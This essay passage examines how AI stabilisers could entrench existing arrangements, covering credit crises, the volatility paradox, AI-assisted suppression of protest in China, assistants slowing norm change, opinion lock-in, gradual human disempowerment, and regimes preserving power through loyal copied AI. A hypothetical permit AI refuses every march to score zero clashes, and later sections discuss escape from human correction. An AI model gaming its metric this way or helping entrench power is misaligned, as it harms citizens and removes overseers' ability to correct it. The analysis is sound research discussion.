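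"Reallocation in the Great Recession: Cleansing or Not?" found that in the downturns before 2007, jobs moved between businesses faster than usual, and the moves raised productivity more than in normal times. In the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, the movement of jobs slowed because job creation fell by more than job losses rose. The moves that did happen raised productivity less than in earlier recessions.

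A plausible reason is the collapse of credit. A mediocre old firm with savings can survive a year without loans, while an excellent young one may not. If so, preventing a banking panic helps newcomers, though it also spares some firms that should close. The study cannot establish the cause, because only one of the recessions it covers was a financial crisis on that scale.

Together with the evidence on zombie firms, this suggests that authorities should protect the overall supply of credit without protecting particular borrowers. They could require banks to recognise their losses and then add new capital, from shareholders or the state, so that banks could afford to stop lending to failing firms. This can cost public money and is unpopular, whereas hiding a loss with another loan appears to cost nothing.

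### How calm encourages borrowing

Even a stabiliser with the right reference can make a later crash worse, because people borrow more when they feel safe. Suppose an investment fund keeps enough capital to survive a fall three times as large as the standard deviation of its assets' monthly returns. If that standard deviation is 4%, the fund needs €12 million of its own money for every €100 million it invests. If a stabiliser halves the standard deviation to 2%, the fund needs only €6 million and borrows the other €94 million. An 8% fall would have left the fund with €4 million when it held €12 million, but now it bankrupts the fund, which has to sell everything and pushes prices down further.

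Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014) analysed this effect in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* and called it the volatility paradox. In their model, risk comes partly from outside events and partly from forced selling by investors who have borrowed heavily. When outside risk falls, investors borrow more, so forced selling still causes severe swings in a crisis, even if outside risk is very low. The model shows that a financial system can be calm without being safe, though it doesn't show that every calm period ends in a crisis.

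Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, collected share prices from 60 countries, spanning up to 211 years. Long periods of unusually low volatility made a banking crisis more likely, and borrowing grew during them. High volatility did not predict crises. Their data cannot fully separate calm that authorities created from calm that arose by itself, but investors deciding how much to borrow may not be able to tell the two apart either.

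The operators of a stabilising AI should therefore watch debt as well as prices. Steady prices would count as a success on the system's own measure, but the debts people took on because of them would appear in other data, perhaps at institutions the system did not cover. The operators could raise capital requirements as volatility fell, to stop the calm from leading to more debt. The equivalent for households would be a stricter borrowing limit in quiet times, which would affect first-time buyers most.

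## Political institutions: from keeping order to entrenching those in power

If a bank regulator misjudges the normal level of credit, voters, courts or a new government can eventually change the rule. A mistaken idea of political order is harder to correct, because a system that enforces it may hold back the very people who would object. The worst case is a bad arrangement that nobody can ever undo. The argument that AI could lead there has five steps:

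1. Authorities delegate the keeping of order to AI.
2. The AI treats the present distribution of power as its reference.
3. It prevents the protest, competition or reform that would have corrected mistakes.
4. People lose the means to change its instructions.
5. The arrangement lasts.

The whole chain happens only if every step does. If each step had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chain would have about a 33% chance. At 50% each, it would have about a 3% chance. Nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities. But the chain can do great harm even if it stops early, since a government that suppresses justified protest for ten years has hurt people even if it then falls.

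### Delegating the keeping of order

Chinese security agencies already use AI to help keep order. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about three million government purchasing contracts. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other security agencies bought from makers of facial recognition software, which identifies people in camera footage.

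Local agencies bought more of it after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to events.

Weather affects whether people protest on a given day, so Beraja and colleagues ran a further check using only the unrest that local weather helped to predict. The estimated effect on police purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, which suggests that even unrest caused partly by temporary weather led police to buy equipment they could keep using.

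A year after buying the software, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits did desk work. This is good evidence that authorities will delegate watching and identifying people to software, but it doesn't show that they will let software decide whom to arrest or which marches to allow.

Competition could push institutions to give AI more control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that organisations that insist on close human oversight will lose to those that don't. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses game theory to describe a related problem. Each person gains by letting AI do the work and skipping the checks, but if everyone does this, shared standards of accuracy decline. Hila argues that communication and institutional rules can prevent this. A rule that courts must refuse police evidence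 no officer has checked would be one example.

Neither argument is supported by measurements, and the first step could fail if officials want to keep making the decisions themselves. Few British financial firms give AI agents broad autonomy, and a government has more to lose than a bank from a system that misjudges a crowd.

### Whose order counts as normal

Security agencies in China wanted less unrest and bought a tool to reduce it. Their purchases are evidence of deliberate suppression by people, but not that an AI told to keep order would start protecting rulers by itself.

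An AI told to keep order could entrench those in power without anyone intending it. Suppose a city lets an AI decide on permits for marches and scores it on the number of violent clashes. If one march in 50 leads to a clash, the AI can get a perfect score by refusing them all. The AI has no preference for any party and applies the same rule to everyone, but the refusals protect the governing party, which can still reach voters through ministries and press conferences, while a new movement may only be able to reach them by marching.

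The two cases need different remedies. The city could reduce accidental suppression by scoring its AI on how many marches take place safely, which would remove the reason to refuse permits. A government that wants fewer marches would reject that change, so deliberate suppression calls for limits on the people giving the instructions.

No experiment has tested the second step in a political system. The simulated agent that took away a diner's sushi shows that a penalty on change can cause interference nobody intended, but a restaurant in a gridworld differs greatly from a parliament. The step would also fail if designers chose a better reference, defining order as elections held on time, officials who obey the courts, and streets without violence. An AI with that reference would treat a cancelled election as a disturbance and an orderly change of government as normal.

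### The effect on later protests

Beraja and colleagues looked at weather that tends to bring unrest and asked whether it brought less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition software. They could not measure the software's effect by comparing places with more of it to places with less, because unrest itself led to purchases.

An extra standard deviation of past police purchases of facial recognition cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half, though cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no significant effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern or well-run local government.

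The estimate is not very precise. In two of its four versions, chance alone would produce a reduction this large between 5% and 10% of the time. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They measured local unrest over a few years, which does not show that the software kept a regime in power.

Their data also cannot show whether the missing protests would have corrected anything. Some of the events they counted were demands for material aid or a change of policy, from which a government can learn that something has gone wrong. The researchers mention an argument that news of local unrest helps China's central government find out what local officials are hiding. If so, suppressing unrest hides evidence of mistakes, as damping a share price does.

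Within two years of a first contract from an agency in an area with recent unrest, a company supplying the software had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Many were for commercial customers, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts did not measurably suffer. Political incumbents can therefore become more secure while a young industry grows quickly, so rapid innovation in a country is not evidence that its politics can still change.

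### How assistants could slow changes in norms

Reform can also fail without police intervention, because fewer people come to want it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The assistants only try to be faithful to their users, and nobody tells them to stabilise anything.

Let V be a person's values, M the assistant's estimate of them, and E the values that suit present conditions. In the simplest version, with one person and one assistant,

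change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M).

People learn from experience at rate w, which moves them towards E. The assistant pulls them back towards its record of what they used to think, with strength α, and updates that record at rate λ. If E moves at a steady speed, people end up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind it.

The full model adds institutions, which follow public opinion at a rate κ. Assistants hold people back, people hold institutions back, and slower institutions then give people less new experience to learn from. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. Norms then change at a fraction of the speed that outside pressures, such as new technology, would produce alone:

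1 / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)].

The table applies these formulas with w at the paper's default of 0.05 and κ set to the same value.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's rate of updating (λ) | Steps by which people lag | Speed of change in norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 420 | 5% |

Norms change at half speed even with no AI, because institutions wait for people and people take time to learn. The further slowing from assistants depends on the ratio of α to λ. An assistant with a strong pull does little extra harm if it keeps up with its user, but a great deal if it relies on an old record. Change never stops in any row, since that would require an assistant that never updated.

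Users may not notice the problem. In the model, people use an assistant less when it disagrees with them, but not when both are out of date. In one simulation, a sudden large change in conditions left everyone's values badly adapted. People whose assistants had a weak pull recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a pull five times as strong stayed badly adapted and kept using the assistants heavily.

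Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the pull whenever a user falls behind. They accept that a real system would need a substitute for E, which is as hard to observe as a share's warranted price. They also acknowledge that their population never changes. In real societies, young people with different views replace older ones, so norms can shift even if no individual changes their mind.

The more doubtful assumption is that assistants pull people back towards their past views. An assistant that argues with its user can speed up a change of mind. Tomašev and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

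### Models that learn from the people they teach

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a different feedback loop. Suppose Ann tells a chatbot that she thinks a new tax will fail. Its developer trains the next version on conversations like hers, and that version tells her the tax will probably fail. She takes this as a second opinion, although it partly repeats her own. She becomes more confident and tells the chatbot so, and the developer trains the next version on that conversation too.

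In their mathematical model, many users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps receiving fresh but noisy evidence. The group settles on a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how far each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With 100 users, it is enough for both kinds of trust to exceed a tenth. Confidence then grows exponentially from repetition, while new evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so whatever people happened to believe early on swamps everything they learn later.

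The condition is harder to meet than it looks because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion also work against lock-in. Lock-in in this model isn't a bias towards the status quo as such, since a new false belief could become fixed as easily as an old one.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with views on disputed topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's views for them. On one topic, the group began in two opposed camps and nearly agreed after 200 rounds. This is unsurprising, because the simulated people trusted the expert and kept hearing an average of the group's opinions.

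Their more interesting evidence comes from records of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower. In other cases variety rose over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the models. The drops could also have happened because different people started using the model, or because the same people started using it for different tasks.

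Simulations like these can show that a result follows from certain assumptions and which assumptions matter most, but not whether the assumptions hold. Researchers would also need to know how quickly real personal assistants notice that a user has changed. They could give some people an assistant that remembers their old opinions and others one that doesn't, then compare how each group's views on a new issue develop over a year.

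### Losing the means to change the instructions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators rely on supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that those supporters can desert them. An army and civil service of loyal machines would remove that limit on their power.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to democracies. People influence the state and the economy deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because both need people to function. A general strike is powerful because it stops services such as trains, so it would put little pressure on the government if AI drove them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would also have less reason to keep its citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, and argue that it could happen without a sudden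 takeover or an AI that seeks power. They think it could become permanent, and even end in human extinction, because economic, cultural and political losses of influence would reinforce one another.

Gradual disempowerment is a different danger from a stabiliser that resists change. In accounts of it, the economy may grow very fast while people lose control over where it goes. An AI told to preserve the share of decisions that people make would work against this loss, so defending the status quo might be what people need in this case.

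It is unclear how far political influence depends on work. Pensioners rarely strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in a state that still depends on their working children. The researchers report that labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so there is no modern economy in which to test the claim. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios combine human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. If voters or governments interrupted that progress while they still could, the fourth step would fail.

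People could also lose control more quietly, if an authority came to depend on a system too heavily to switch it off.

### How long an arrangement could last

Dictatorships often end when the dictator dies or the heirs quarrel. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that AI as capable as people could remove such causes of change. Software doesn't age, and stored copies can be used to detect and correct any drift in its goals. They concluded that an institution built on such AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years or longer if it was strong enough to defend itself. They did not claim that this was likely.

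*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a regime might entrench itself by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries because people can copy them exactly, and with AI a regime could copy its officials too. Two countries could also let AI systems enforce a treaty, which might then bind them even after both regretted it.

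Exact copying also preserves mistakes. A model that upheld the rules of 2030 would have to apply them to inventions and disputes that nobody had imagined. Reinterpreting the rules would change the arrangement, but applying them unchanged might leave the state weaker than its neighbours. A regime therefore seems able to last for centuries only if it has no serious rivals anywhere, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse pay attention to world government. This is the most speculative step, and there is no direct evidence for or against it from existing systems.

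### Forces that favour change

Elections and courts are a safeguard because they don't depend on rulers noticing their own mistakes. An election, for example, is held on schedule whether or not the government thinks it is needed. But the safeguard fails if machines that follow the government's orders count the votes and enforce the rulings.

*The Digital Gorilla* proposes extending the separation of powers so that the people, the state, companies and AI systems all check one another. The proposal explicitly assumes a liberal democracy. The evidence of AI suppressing unrest comes from China, which lacks the independent courts and competitive elections that the proposal would build on.

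Rival AI systems could also help. An opposition party could use one to examine a government's budget, and a court could use another to check police evidence. But the rivals would need comparable computing power and data, and the police have camera footage that no opposition party can get. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. They add that surveillance can also protect freedom, for example by exposing a group planning a coup.

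Another reply is that AI will bring far more change than it prevents. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which would make it hard to keep society unchanged. But people and institutions would not speed up to match. They compare this to living through the last century's inventions while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. In the model of personal assistants, the gap between people's values and the conditions they live in grows in proportion to the speed of change, so change that is ten times as fast makes the gap ten times as large. Rulers facing constant emergencies might also delegate more, which would strengthen the first step of the argument.

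### Permanence that people want

Some laws should be hard to change. A ban on torture does little to protect people if a frightened majority can quickly lift it. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their model assumes society always moves in a good direction, and that attachment to older values could protect people if human rights were being eroded. An AI that resisted that erosion would have a good reason to defend the status quo.

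People have also entrenched injustice. The US constitution originally barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people before 1808. The framers thought they had good reasons, and the people who suffered most had no vote. An AI that enforced today's political arrangements might protect something that later generations will find just as shameful.

Developers face a version of this choice when they write guidance for their models, since fixed rules are predictable but can fail badly in situations nobody foresaw.

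A sensible compromise is to protect the means of correcting mistakes more strongly than any particular result. Free speech, fair elections and the right to change an AI's instructions would be very hard to remove, while tax rates, borders and the choice of government would stay open to change. Even these protections would need a slow amendment process, such as a two-thirds vote in two successive parliaments. The AI's authority could end after every election unless the new parliament renewed it.
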